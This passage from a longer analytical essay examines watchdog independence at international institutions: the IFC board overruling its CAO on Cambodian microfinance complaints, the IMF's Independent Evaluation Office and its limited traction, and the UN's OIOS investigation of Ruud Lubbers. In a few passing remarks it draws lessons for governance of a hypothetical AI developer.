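Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. In Cambodia, the number of borrowers grew from about 378,000 to 1.47 million between 2005 and 2024, and the average loan rose above $5,100, more than four times the median yearly income per person, according to IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026). Lenders there once relied on groups of borrowers to guarantee one another's repayments, but they now lend mostly to individuals, usually with the borrower's land as collateral.

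In February 2022 two Cambodian groups, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the CAO on behalf of 19 borrowers, one of whom later dropped out. The borrowers had taken loans from one or more of six lenders that the IFC had financed, directly or through investment funds. They said aggressive lending and debt collection had driven them to sell land. Some had cut back on food or could no longer pay for health care and schooling.

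The CAO accepted the complaint in April 2022. The parties could not agree to mediation, so the CAO passed the case to its compliance staff in November. IFC management replied that its environmental and social policy does not apply to how a lender treats its borrowers, and it kept to that argument for the next four years. It offered to help the complainants take their cases to the lenders, but their representatives did not accept. The complainants feared reprisals, and the IFC learned almost nothing about them until 2025.

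On June 13, 2023, after a seven-month review, the CAO decided to investigate, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2023). Management asked the board to reverse the decision under the still-untested 2021 procedure, according to The Diplomat's *Will the World Bank's IFC Uphold or Destroy Its Internal Watchdog's Independence?* (2023). It presented its case to a board committee on July 21, and the directors gave themselves until July 28 to decide. Management later withdrew its objection, ICIJ writes, and the investigation continued. The directors did not have to decide whether the policy applied, though a ruling then could have saved two years of work.

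On October 14, 2025, the CAO delivered its 142-page report on 13 investments that the IFC had made between 2004 and 2021. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the CAO found that the IFC had not met its obligations to protect poor and vulnerable people, to ensure that lenders had adequate complaint procedures, and to prevent harm to Indigenous Peoples and their land. ICIJ journalists who reviewed an earlier draft reported that it had described the problems at the lenders in far more detail.

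IFC staff met all 18 complainants in November 2025. All reported feeling pressured or threatened by loan officers, and most had sold land to repay their debts. But all had also borrowed from other lenders, and they confirmed that the IFC-financed lenders had not seized their land. Only one had ever used a complaint procedure in Cambodia.

In its formal response on February 5, 2026, management accepted that the harms were serious but declined to present an action plan because, in its view, the IFC had broken no policy.

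### What the board decided

The directors sided with management on June 23 and announced their decision the next day. In a statement that the IFC (2026) published, they "recognized that there has been no policy noncompliance." They also approved a Special Management Action Plan for the 18 complainants. The IFC would hire a local facilitator to help them with matters such as loan restructuring, later repayment dates or lower interest, and would support them in using complaint and mediation services in Cambodia. For borrowers in general, it would support the creation of a financial ombudsman and better training for about 65,000 loan officers. The complainants got a plan that the CAO would monitor, which management had not offered in February.

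Janine Ferretti, the CAO's director general, resigned on June 25, effective August 1. She wrote in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (Ferretti, 2026) that she had made the choice "in the wake of the Board's decision." The directors accepted her resignation the same day. In a second statement from the IFC (2026), they thanked her and promised that the CAO would keep working under its existing policies and mandates.

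On July 6 the CAO (2026) published the full decision, which went much further than the June 24 statement. The board had ordered the CAO to suspend all its cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the directors discussed the policy. The CAO and ICIJ both counted one such case in Rwanda, but the CAO listed nine in Cambodia and ICIJ counted ten. The board also told the CAO to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help as the first 18 instead of an investigation.

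The suspension is harder to justify than the ruling on the first complaint. Nine more Cambodian complaints were in mediation in February, according to management's report, and mediation does not require anyone to decide whether the IFC broke a rule. The lenders were taking part, though they objected that the cases were taking resources from other solutions. Arna Hartmann of Johns Hopkins University, who has worked with development banks on accountability, told ICIJ that such a suspension was unheard of. She said the CAO would now have to send people back to IFC management.

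### The argument for the board

The IFC's case starts with the wording of its 2012 Sustainability Policy, which concerns the effects of the business activity it supports on the environment and on "surrounding community and workers". The IFC argues that when its money passes through a microfinance lender, that activity is whatever the borrower does with the loan. On this reading, if a farmer borrows to grow cassava, the policy covers harm that the cassava field does to the neighbors, but not the terms of the farmer's loan. The policy also does not list customers among the people it protects.

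The IFC says it deals with the treatment of borrowers separately, through the Client Protection Principles, an industry standard against excessive debt and abusive collection. Its staff check a lender's policies and a sample of its loan files before investing, write the principles into the contract and visit every year. Other development banks also keep consumer protection separate from their environmental and social rules. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Asian Development Bank (ADB) recently clarified that theirs cover it only where it concerns product safety. The IFC acknowledges that the European Investment Bank has taken the opposite approach since 2022.

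According to the IFC, the CAO treated borrowers as covered because the policy does not expressly exclude them. One objection is that a watchdog that may not judge whether a policy is adequate should not be able to widen it either, especially for investments the IFC has already made. This objection is strong, because staff cannot follow a rule they were never told about.

The IFC also doubts that its money caused the harm. The complainants had borrowed from many lenders over the years, some since 2007, and drought, floods and the pandemic had cut their incomes. The IFC does not accept that microfinance has been bad for Cambodia. A World Bank study in 2019 found that the growth of small loans had helped households, partly by replacing moneylenders who charged more. Stricter rules could lead lenders to avoid the poorest borrowers, who would then have to go back to moneylenders.

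### The argument against it

The IFC interprets the policy as protecting the cassava farmer's neighbors but not the farmer who sells the field to repay the loan. Human Rights Watch objects that the board has in effect accepted that microfinance borrowers do not count as people affected by the project. That conclusion is odd because the investment was meant to reach those borrowers.

The text is also less clear than the IFC suggests. In its report, the IFC quotes a definition from its Performance Standards, the detailed requirements that go with the policy. Under that definition, a "project" can include a financial firm with an existing portfolio, which somewhat supports the CAO's view that lending is itself part of the business activity.

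The findings on Indigenous land present a bigger problem for the board because they concern the surrounding community, which the policy covers on any reading. Seven of the 18 complainants are Indigenous, and the individually titled land they had put up as collateral overlapped with their communities' land. The CAO found that lenders had accepted such land without the communities' consent, and that the IFC had relied on the lenders' assurances about the risks.

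In response to this part of the case, the IFC says that five of the seven sold their land to other members of the community, that the two remaining disputes are over, and that a ban on using such land as collateral would discriminate against Indigenous borrowers. It adds that lenders could not use land registers to check for overlapping claims. But these arguments are about whether harm occurred and what lenders could reasonably have known, and they do not follow from the claim that consumer protection lies outside the policy.

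Critics also consider the help inadequate. Human Rights Watch points out that the plan contains no compensation, debt relief or return of land, and sends people to complaint procedures that both Human Rights Watch and the CAO had found ineffective. The IFC replies that Cambodia has since opened a Financial Consumer Center, which received 276 complaints between January and September 2025 and reported 81 percent of them resolved. That is encouraging, although the figure is the center's own. Only 11 of the 18 complainants said they still owed money to lenders the IFC had financed, so restructuring loans from those lenders can do little for the other seven.

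The decision also leaves no independent body to hear complaints about the IFC's separate system for borrowers. Borrowers can complain to their lender, to Cambodian institutions or to IFC management. The World Bank Group's evaluation office reviews the IFC's programs in this field but does not hear individual cases.

### Interpreting a policy or judging its own case?

The directors have a good claim to interpret the Sustainability Policy, because the board approved it and gave the CAO its mandate. If the CAO had the last word on what every policy meant, it could make policy, and no government would have agreed to that. The directors also separated what the policy covers from what it should cover, and said they would consider the latter when the IFC next updates the policy.

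But, as at Mundra, a finding against the IFC also reflected badly on the directors, and this one concerned a business that the Group's leaders want to expand. The directors published no legal reasoning, and their statement did not address the findings on Indigenous land. Management had first raised the objection in 2022 and brought it to the directors in 2023, but they ruled only after the CAO had investigated and found fault.

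The board members did not publish their votes either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the major shareholders led the decision or whether anyone dissented. In a joint statement, WEED's *World Bank Board denies recourse to millions of victims of predatory lending*, a coalition of campaign groups asked the board to disclose how each member voted. More than 100 organizations and experts objected to the decision, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026).

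On the narrow question of how lenders treat customers, the IFC's reading of the policy is at least as plausible as the CAO's. How the board reached its decision is much harder to defend. It could have asked outside lawyers for a published opinion in 2023, or clarified the policy for future investments and let the CAO's findings stand. Instead, the directors interpreted the policy after the fact and so judged their own case. They could do the same with almost any finding that depends on a disputed word. A single AI developer would be especially exposed to this problem, because its founders would have to write rules for a technology that keeps changing, and many of its disputes would be about what the rules cover.

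### The merger

Two weeks before they overruled the CAO, the directors decided to replace it. On June 8, 2026, the Group's boards voted to combine the CAO, the Inspection Panel and the World Bank's Dispute Resolution Service in one Independent Accountability Mechanism (the "merged mechanism"). Campaign groups had learned of the task force's review at the Group's 2025 annual meetings, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank establishes task force to evaluate merger* (2025).

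The task force's draft of March 2026 gave practical reasons for a merger. Complainants often don't know which part of the Group is paying for a project, and sometimes more than one part is. When people complained about the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, the CAO, the Dispute Resolution Service and the African Development Bank's complaint mechanism had to run one mediation under three sets of rules. For a planned dam in Bhutan financed by both the World Bank and the IFC, the board had to improvise, choosing the Panel to hear any complaints but giving complainants the CAO's longer deadline.

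There were also reasons to keep the bodies apart. The World Bank lends to governments, which are represented on its board and work with it for decades, while the IFC's clients are companies that may leave after one loan. Investigating money that has passed through an investment fund and then a local lender takes specialized knowledge. The draft itself found the existing bodies effective overall, and Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, an American group that represents communities in such cases, concluded that a merger was not strictly necessary, according to the group's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*.

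The draft set out three structural options. The mildest would have kept the three bodies separate, with one website for complaints, more similar rules and some shared resources. It would have caused the least disruption and preserved the staff's specialized experience. The boards chose the other end of the range under discussion, a single body for all of the Group's operations.

The boards left the merged mechanism's rules for later. On June 9, the World Bank announced that it would write a new policy framework based on "non-regression," meaning that the merger should not weaken existing protections. The boards released the task force's final report only after voting, so campaign groups could not see beforehand what had changed since the draft, as the Bretton Woods Project complained. It was also unclear whether the merged mechanism would have a truly independent compliance unit.

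The choice of rules matters because the CAO and the Panel differ on so much. People harmed by IFC projects will lose a protection they have now if the merged mechanism needs the board's authorization to investigate, as the Panel does, while people harmed by World Bank projects will gain one if it can open cases itself, as the CAO does. The task force recommended adopting the stronger rule where good practice is well established, but it acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as regression. The microfinance order makes this harder to settle. Microfinance borrowers should be able to complain again if the starting point is the CAO's mandate in early June, but if it is the mandate in July, the merged mechanism could exclude them without this formally counting as regression.

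The World Bank had also promised that the merger would not affect active or pending cases. Strictly speaking, the boards did not break that promise, because they suspended the microfinance cases for another reason, but that does not help the complainants.

### Choosing the new head

The boards filled the vacant leadership posts with people who already had other jobs. They made Ibrahim Pam, the chair of the Inspection Panel, acting head of the CAO as well from August 2, according to the CAO (2026). This put him in charge of investigating both sides of the Group before the boards had written the rules for a merged mechanism. The World Bank (2026) announced that Sabine Bernabè, who leads the Group's evaluation office, would also run the Dispute Resolution Service from July 20.

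The permanent head will matter more than any head of the old bodies, because one person will lead investigations, mediation and advice for the whole Group. Like a Panel member, the head will serve a single five-year term and cannot work for the Group afterwards, according to CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026).

These rules don't address the first appointment. The boards led the recruitment, only weeks after the IFC's directors overruled the CAO and accepted its head's resignation. In a July interview with ICIJ, Amoako asked whether a merged mechanism would have the independent leadership it needed. The directors would have struggled to reassure critics about this without giving outsiders a real say in the choice.

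On November 4 the boards named Woochong Um, a Korean who had spent about three decades at the ADB, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026). He was the ADB's managing director general from 2021 to 2024 and then led the Global Energy Alliance for People and Planet, a nonprofit. At the ADB he reported to the president and oversaw the office responsible for environmental and social safeguards, according to OECD's *Woochong Um*. He and the president's office also oversaw the Special Project Facilitator, which handles the problem-solving side of the ADB's complaint system.

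Um therefore knows how complaints look from inside a development bank, and he has no career at the World Bank Group to defend. But he has mostly been a manager whose decisions a watchdog would check. That isn't evidence that he will favor management, and his first decisions will be a better guide. He takes office on January 18, 2027, and will inherit the suspended microfinance cases unless the directors settle the policy question first.

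## How independent is the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office?

The IMF has no complaint mechanism, so a pensioner who loses part of her income because her government cut spending under an IMF program cannot ask anyone at the IMF to investigate. The organization's main watchdog is the Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), which studies whether IMF policies worked and recommends changes. Its findings do not entitle anyone to a remedy, so the IMF's board has had less reason to overrule it than the IFC's board had with the CAO. The office has published some blunt reports, but it is less clear how often they led to changes.

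### Why the IMF waited until 2001

The World Bank has had evaluators since the 1970s, but the IMF relied on reviews by its own staff and, in the late 1990s, on outside experts whom the board hired for single studies. According to *Time for a reboot at a critical time for multilateralism* (Kaberuka, Chia and Meyersson, 2018), this arrangement had three faults: the IMF took a long time to agree on subjects, the outsiders did not always understand how the IMF worked, and they had left by the time somebody needed to check whether their advice had been followed.

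Secrecy also delayed the office. Until the mid-1990s the IMF published hardly any of the papers its board discussed, and a public evaluation would have been out of place. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 made this harder to defend. The IMF lent large sums to Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea on conditions that critics blamed for deepening the recessions there, and it had no independent body to judge whether the critics were right. In 2000 the board agreed to create an evaluation office, which opened the following year. One of its first reports, in 2003, examined the crises in Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. By mid-2026 the office had completed about 40 evaluations.

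### What the office may do

The *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025) sets out the current rules. The board appoints the head for a single six-year term, which it can extend by up to a year, only in exceptional circumstances. The head can never join the IMF's regular staff afterwards. But the board may dismiss the head at any time, and the policy, unlike the Inspection Panel's rules, does not limit the grounds.

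The head of the office chooses the staff, most of whom come from outside the IMF, and nobody else may direct their work. The office has 18 posts, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The head draws up the budget in consultation with the executive directors, and the board approves it without going through management's budget office. The office spent $7.18 million in fiscal year 2025. Its budget has not grown in real terms since fiscal year 2011, but it underspent by 6 percent in 2025 because some posts were unfilled, so a lack of money does not seem to limit its work.

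The head also decides alone which topics the office evaluates. The office first collects suggestions from governments, IMF staff, campaign groups and the public, draws up a list of about ten, and discusses it with the directors.

The main restriction is in the office's terms of reference, which tell it to avoid "interfering with operational activities, including current programs." This is reasonable in that criticism from another part of the IMF could wreck loan negotiations with a government. But *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024) points out that someone who wanted to block an evaluation could argue that nearly all the IMF's work is current. It also finds that most other international lenders have no such rule. A single AI developer would have one main program, which would always be current, so a similar clause could prevent its evaluators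 from studying almost everything they needed to.

IMF staff must hand over the documents the office asks for, except legal advice, personal information about employees, and anything inside management's "zone of privacy." That zone covers confidential exchanges between the managing director or the deputies and people outside the IMF, as well as exchanges within and between their own offices. If a department refuses a request, the chair of the board's Evaluation Committee mediates, and the board has the final say. The rules for interviews are stronger, because staff members cannot decline and the office approaches them individually, without telling their managers.

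Once the office's head has approved a report, nobody may change it except to correct small factual errors. The office's terms of reference include a strong presumption that reports will be published, but the board can withhold one in exceptional circumstances.

The office therefore does well on the first five of the six parts of independence, apart from the ease of dismissal and the zone of privacy. It has much less control over what happens after it makes a finding.

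### From a topic to a finished action

In June 2024 the office completed an evaluation of how the IMF had moved into newer fields, such as climate change and gender. What followed shows what can happen to a recommendation after the evaluators finish.

An evaluation begins with an issues paper, which the office discusses with the board and publishes. The evaluators then collect documents, interview people and run surveys. Over the past decade, the average evaluation took 23 months and produced nine background papers and a main report of about 28,000 words. The office now aims for 18 months. Staff comment on the drafts, but the evaluators don't have to accept the comments.

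Before the board discusses the report, the managing director circulates a written position on each recommendation. Under the board's unusual "rule of silence," a director who does not comment on a recommendation counts as agreeing with the managing director. Suppose the managing director opposes a recommendation, ten of the 25 directors speak in favor of it, and the other fifteen say nothing. The board counts those fifteen as opposed, and they do not have to give a reason.

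The board also endorses only the general recommendation and leaves the office's specific suggestions to management. In the 2024 evaluation there were four general recommendations:

- The IMF should have a better process for deciding whether to enter a new field.
- It should track how much it spends on each field.
- It should explain more clearly how staff should cover new fields when they check on members' economies.
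- The board should approve a statement of principles for working with other organizations.

Management then writes an action plan, called a Management Implementation Plan, which the 2025 policy requires it to present within six months. The Evaluation Committee discussed the plan for this evaluation on February 25, 2025, about eight months after the evaluators had finished, and the board approved it on March 19. The IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations from the IEO Evaluation* (2025) relied heavily on work the IMF had already scheduled, including a large review of its surveillance (its regular checks on members' economies) due in 2026.

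By November 2025 the IMF had completed one of the promised actions, updating the guidance that tells staff when and how deeply to cover new fields, according to its *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025). The IMF's internal auditors prepare the report each year. They took over the job in 2014 from the strategy department, which also helps to write the plans and so had been checking its own promises.

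The auditors check only whether management has taken the actions it listed, not whether those actions solved the problems the evaluators found. In one case, management adopted a new measure of how long the IMF officials responsible for a country stay in that job. The auditors could count the action as complete, but the evaluators doubted that the measure would give small and fragile states the continuity they needed, and the directors broadly shared their concern.

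The 2025 report covers 48 actions from 11 plans. The IMF completed 24 of them in the preceding year. Of the remaining 24, 16 were overdue, including 11 that were newly overdue. The 50 percent completion rate is better than the 35 percent average over the previous seven reports and close to the 54 percent in 2024, when the IMF completed 49 of 91 actions.

These figures make the IMF look somewhat better than it should, because management writes the actions and sets the deadlines, and can later change them. In 2022 it reformulated eight actions that had gone off track. Older commitments have been the hardest to meet. The IMF's *Eighth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2017) found that only three of the 19 actions completed that year came from the older plans. Follow-up on a 2013 evaluation of the IMF as an adviser to governments was still open in 2025,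 when the auditors first proposed closing it.

The auditors say that the evaluation office is better placed to judge whether the actions worked. The office has updated earlier evaluations ten times, but the latest update in its 2025 list dates from December 2019. The 2024 panel of outside reviewers declined to assess individual recommendations because this was outside its task. For most of the recent evaluations, then, nobody has checked whether the completed actions worked, though the 2025 policy provides for more studies that revisit old findings.

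### The report on the financial crisis

In January 2011 the office completed a report on why the IMF had not seen the global financial crisis coming. The evaluators studied the IMF's surveillance from 2004 to 2007. They read internal and published documents, interviewed staff, executive directors and national officials, and surveyed IMF economists.

The Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF had given few clear warnings before the financial crisis. The IMF's main message had been optimistic, and it had praised financial practices in the United States that later contributed to the crisis. The evaluators blamed groupthink, departments that did not combine their information, and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's own chief economist, had warned in a widely noticed speech that modern finance might be making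 the world riskier, but this hardly affected the IMF's surveillance.

The report also openly described the influence of large countries. Economists told the evaluators that they had good reason not to contradict those countries' authorities, because management might not support them. The United States had not agreed to a full IMF examination of its financial system before the crisis.

Management and the board broadly accepted the findings. It helped that the report was about the years before Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the managing director who received it, took office in November 2007. The crisis had also made the main conclusion hard to dispute.

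The IMF did change, but not only because of the evaluators. In September 2010, before they had finished, the board made regular examinations compulsory for 25 countries and territories with important financial systems, including the United States. Kaberuka and colleagues credit the IMF with major improvements in how it monitors financial systems and how trouble spreads between them. In 2019 the evaluation office found that this work had improved substantially but was still uneven. The crisis would probably have forced most of these changes without a report. The evaluators' contribution was to explain why intelligent people had missed the danger. That explanation is harder to turn into an action with a deadline, because a guidance note cannot make an economist willing to contradict the US Treasury.

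### Greece, Ireland and Portugal

The 2016 report on the euro crisis was more awkward because some of the people responsible for the decisions were still in power and Greece was still negotiating over its rescue.

In May 2010 the IMF and the euro-area governments agreed to lend Greece €110 billion, including €30 billion from the IMF. Under rules from 2002, the IMF could make a loan that large only if the country's debt was highly likely to be sustainable, and IMF staff could not confirm that Greece's was. The IMF could have required Greece to restructure its debts first, at the expense of its creditors, which included French and German banks. Instead, it added an exception to the rule for cases that threatened the international financial system.

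The evaluators worked from IMF documents, interviews and background papers, some of them by outside economists. They found that the directors had received no early warning of the rule change before approving it along with the loan, and that the IMF's forecasts had been too optimistic. They also found that working with the European Commission and the European Central Bank, in the group known as the troika, had exposed the staff's technical judgments to political pressure.

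The IEO's evaluators could not always establish who had decided what. Staff had prepared many documents outside the usual channels, and nobody could find written records on some sensitive matters. The evaluators said openly that this limited what they could conclude about the roles of management and staff.

Christine Lagarde, the managing director, welcomed the report and accepted much of it. But she rejected the premise of its recommendation to limit political intervention in technical work, saying the office had not established it. Her objection was fair, but the missing records may be one reason the evidence was thin. Lagarde was also responding to criticism of a rescue she had helped negotiate in 2010 as France's finance minister.

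Kaberuka and colleagues report that people inside and outside the IMF disagreed about whether the evaluation was allowed, given the ban on interfering with current programs. They praise the board and management for letting it go ahead, and management for reminding staff to cooperate fully. In 2017 the IMF set out when evaluators may attend board meetings. Evaluators can now attend any relevant to their work, except those with restricted attendance. The 2025 policy also gives them the right to take disputes over documents to the board.

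These changes would help if a department refused to hand over a file. They would help less in another case like Greece's, because political pressure would most likely come through a finance minister's calls to the managing director, which fall inside the zone of privacy. A right of access also doesn't help when nobody kept a record.

The board abolished the exemption in January 2016, six months before the report came out. The US Congress had pressed for this the month before, when it approved an increase in the IMF's resources. The evaluators were therefore criticizing a rule that the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, had already helped to remove.

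The evaluators returned to the subject in December 2024 with a study of 38 exceptionally large loans made between 2002 and mid-2023. The IMF still had not comprehensively reviewed its rules for such loans since 2004, and had adjusted them to suit particular countries. Only about a third of the programs had succeeded. The evaluators found no direct evidence that staff had shaped their assessments to justify loans that had already been decided on, but many people believed the assessments were biased.

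The directors broadly supported all five recommendations, the first of which was a comprehensive review of the rules. Management agreed to do this review, but only after finishing a separate one on how the IMF designs its programs, which it has already postponed. A weakness that became obvious in 2010 still had no comprehensive review fifteen years later, though nobody at the IMF openly opposed one.

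### Climate change and a hostile shareholder

The office's evaluation of the IMF's climate work is the most recent evidence of how the office deals with a major shareholder's wishes. The office published the issues paper in September 2024, when the Biden administration supported the climate work, and finished the evaluation under the Trump administration. In April 2025 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the IMF spent too much time and money on climate change, gender and social issues. Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) describes the United States as increasingly hostile to climate action.

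The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office was willing to contradict the main American complaint about the IMF's climate work. Its report *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026) found that the work had been of high value to many members, especially poor ones, and had not significantly crowded out other work. The office also warned that the IMF might now cut back so far that it could no longer provide services that members wanted.

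It did find that the IMF had launched its climate strategy without enough clarity about its own role, and that many staff felt rushed into subjects they knew little about. It also found that loans under a new facility for long-term problems were often too short for the reforms they were meant to support.

The office reported that most countries wanted the IMF to do at least as much climate work as before, but members holding about a third of its quotas (their capital shares) wanted less. It did not name those members. The United States holds only about a sixth of the quotas, so it cannot have been the only one.

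When the board met on May 27, most directors agreed the IMF's climate work was valuable and needed continued support, according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2026). A few thought it might have displaced the IMF's core work, and that the evaluators should have asked whether it fell within the mandate. A few also opposed the recommendation to strengthen climate lending. "A few" directors can cast a large share of the votes, so the opposition may have been stronger than it sounds. The office published the evaluation on June 5 (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, *IEO Releases Evaluation of The IMF and Climate Change*, 2026).

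Management's reply was friendly but preserved much of its own discretion. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva supported one recommendation fully and two with qualifications. She disputed the evaluators' claim that the recommendations would cost little, and said it was for management to decide how to allocate staff between departments. Her action plan is due in late November 2026.

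The IMF had already reduced its climate coverage before the evaluation appeared, a change its largest shareholder wanted. According to the Independent Evaluation Office, one measure of how widely the IMF's country reports covered climate issues fell from about 53 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025, and another fell from about 32 percent to 19 percent. Management had begun a streamlining exercise, and staff had noticed that climate work had less support from above.

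This is good evidence that the office can publish a conclusion that the United States dislikes. But the report also praised work that management had championed and most members valued. A harder test would be a report that displeased the United States, management and most of the board at once. The office may be moving towards more difficult subjects. Its *Progress Report to the IMFC* (April 2026) announced an evaluation of political economy considerations in the IMF's work, which could lead the office back to the questions about political pressure that it could not settle in 2016.

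### What four outside panels concluded

The board has commissioned four external evaluations of the office. A recurring topic in them is "traction," meaning whether the office's recommendations change what the IMF does. García-Silva and colleagues summarize the first three evaluations.

| Year | Panel (chair first) | Independence | Traction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Karin Lissakers, Ishrat Husain, Ngaire Woods | Essential to the office's credibility, but employment rules could create conflicts of interest | No systematic follow-up, and a danger that the office would become bureaucratic and marginal |
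| 2013 | José Antonio Ocampo, Stephen Pickford, Cyrus Rustomjee | The office had done its job well, but management's part in the follow-up created potential conflicts of interest | The IMF often failed to carry out recommendations fully |
| 2018 | Donald Kaberuka, Chia Der Jiun, Pernilla Meyersson | Firmly established | "Too little impact" |
| 2024 | Pablo García-Silva, Daouda Sembene, Zhongxia Jin | Firmly established, but the ban on interference is too vague | Better follow-up, still at risk of becoming bureaucratic |

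Over the years, the panels grew more confident about the office's independence but kept worrying about its influence. The 2018 panel, the harshest, found that IMF staff knew little about the office's work and that senior staff mostly said they learned little from it. The panel blamed the board for not holding management to account for slow progress, management for giving staff no reason to care, and the office for writing long reports without doing enough to persuade anyone.

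These panels have also had some influence. The internal auditors took over the monitoring the year after the 2013 panel criticized it. The secretary's department now drafts the summary of the board's discussion, as the 2018 panel asked, and the office now evaluates policies at an early stage, as the 2024 panel recommended. But the 2018 panel also asked the board to review the ban on interference. The ban remains, with a procedure for informal consultation about what it means.

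Most of the panelists knew the IMF from the inside. All three members of the 2018 panel seem to have held posts in its governance. Lissakers had earlier represented the United States on the board, and Jin had represented China. Former directors know where to look for problems, and the 2018 panel did not shield the board from criticism. But former directors may take it for granted that the office should mainly serve the board, and they are less likely to ask whether the board itself is the problem.

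The panels' remedies for poor traction could also weaken the office's independence. The 2018 and 2024 panels both wanted the office to consult management more often, and management to suggest topics. The 2024 panel also proposed that evaluators discuss their findings informally with staff before drafting recommendations. Such talks can produce advice the IMF can use, but they also give management a chance to talk the evaluators out of an unwelcome recommendation before the board or the public has seen it. The head of the office still decides, so its independence depends heavily on who holds that post.

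### Candor without consequences?

A cynic would say that the IMF tolerates frank evaluators because they cannot force it to act, and a good deal supports this view. When board members stay silent, their silence counts in management's favor, and management writes its own list of actions. Management can therefore welcome a report with almost no consequences for itself, as it did again when it responded to the office's study of budget advice in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2025).

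The IMF also benefits from being criticized in public. In a survey for the 2024 panel, 87 percent of staff respondents said that improving transparency and the IMF's credibility with outsiders should be one of the office's top priorities, while only 46 percent said the same of helping the IMF learn. Response rates in the panel's surveys were only around 10 to 15 percent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that many staff value the office more for improving the IMF's reputation than for its advice.

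The opposite view is that the reports change policy slowly, by giving people who already want a reform an official document to quote. The IMF has rewritten guidance, improved its response to crises and finished about half its outstanding actions in each of the past two years. After the 2016 report, it produced guidance on lending to countries in a currency union. The office has no powers, so it could hardly have brought about these real changes if everyone had ignored it.

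The evidence supports a narrower version of each view. The office has had the most influence when a crisis or a major shareholder was already pushing the IMF the same way, and on matters that staff could settle by writing new guidance. It has had much less when a recommendation would have limited management's discretion or exposed management's dealings with powerful governments. The office's lack of power has probably also protected it. The IFC's board had to accept or reject the CAO's findings about Cambodia, because accepting them would have committed the IFC to a response. The IMF's board can endorse a recommendation and then put off acting on it until the next review, which causes less scandal than overruling a watchdog but may change just as little.

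## Could the UN's internal investigators act against the UN's own leaders?

Unlike the IMF's evaluators, who judge policies and rarely accuse anyone by name, the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) investigates individual staff for fraud, harassment and other misconduct. It also audits UN departments and evaluates their work. Its investigators have reported on very senior officials. But OIOS is part of the organization the Secretary-General runs, and he usually decides what happens to the people it reports on, many of whom he appointed.

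### Independent, under the Secretary-General

The General Assembly created OIOS in July 1994 through resolution 48/218 B. That spring, the US Congress had passed a law to withhold part of the American contribution until the UN had an independent inspector. Congress had also used funding to force the creation of the World Bank's Inspection Panel a year earlier.

The resolution gives OIOS "operational independence under the authority of the Secretary-General." This means OIOS can start and report on any audit or investigation it considers necessary, with unrestricted access to staff and documents, according to its *How we work*. But the office exists to help the Secretary-General carry out his own oversight duties, and its head controls staff and money only through powers he has delegated, an arrangement OIOS calls "a certain degree of autonomy."

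The rules strongly protect the independence of the head of OIOS. The Secretary-General chooses the head after consulting member states, and the Assembly must approve the choice. The head serves a single five-year term. The Secretary-General can dismiss the head only for cause and with the Assembly's agreement, so he has less power over the head of OIOS than the IMF's board has over its chief evaluator.

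OIOS reports to the Secretary-General and the Assembly, according to OIOS's *Who we are*. When it sends the Assembly a report, the Secretary-General can attach comments but cannot change the text. Until December 2004, most audit reports went only to him and the managers concerned. That month, the Assembly gave every member state the right to ask for any OIOS report. Reports on individuals mostly remain confidential.

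Like other internal oversight offices, OIOS can only recommend discipline. If the evidence points to a crime, national prosecutors may need the Secretary-General to waive the official's immunity first.

The resolution does not set out how anyone would investigate the Secretary-General. In 2020 the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects organizations across the UN system, recommended that governing bodies adopt formal procedures for complaints against the heads of UN organizations. Without such a procedure, OIOS's investigators would have to build a case against the Secretary-General, who nominates their chief, and then submit it to his office.

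### The complaint against Ruud Lubbers

In the spring of 2004 Cynthia Brzak, an American employee of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), complained to OIOS about the agency's head, Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister. She said he had grabbed her at the end of a meeting in his office the previous December. Lubbers replied that he had made a friendly gesture and that nothing improper had happened.

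In a confidential report to Secretary-General Kofi Annan in June, OIOS concluded that Lubbers had sexually harassed Brzak and abused his authority, and recommended that Annan act. Annan took legal advice, decided in July that the evidence did not sustain the complaint, and closed the case.

Annan may have had good reasons, because lawyers can honestly disagree with investigators about how much proof a charge needs. But he had nominated Lubbers for the job, and because the report was secret, hardly anyone could compare his decision with the evidence. OIOS made some use of its right to report to the Assembly by recording in its annual report that autumn that it had supported the allegations and recommended action.

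Nothing further happened until February 2005, when the *Independent*, a British newspaper, obtained the investigators' report and published extracts. Lubbers resigned within days, still denying the accusations and saying he was leaving in the interests of the agency. Brzak later sued the UN, Annan and Lubbers in New York, where a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that immunity barred her claims.

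OIOS was able to investigate the head of an agency that funded some of its work, and to put an unwelcome conclusion in writing. But the Secretary-General could set that conclusion aside, and he changed course only after the press published evidence he had read eight months earlier.

### The auditors in the Oil-for-Food program

OIOS at least got to investigate Lubbers. In the Oil-for-Food program, its auditors never reached the decisions that mattered most.

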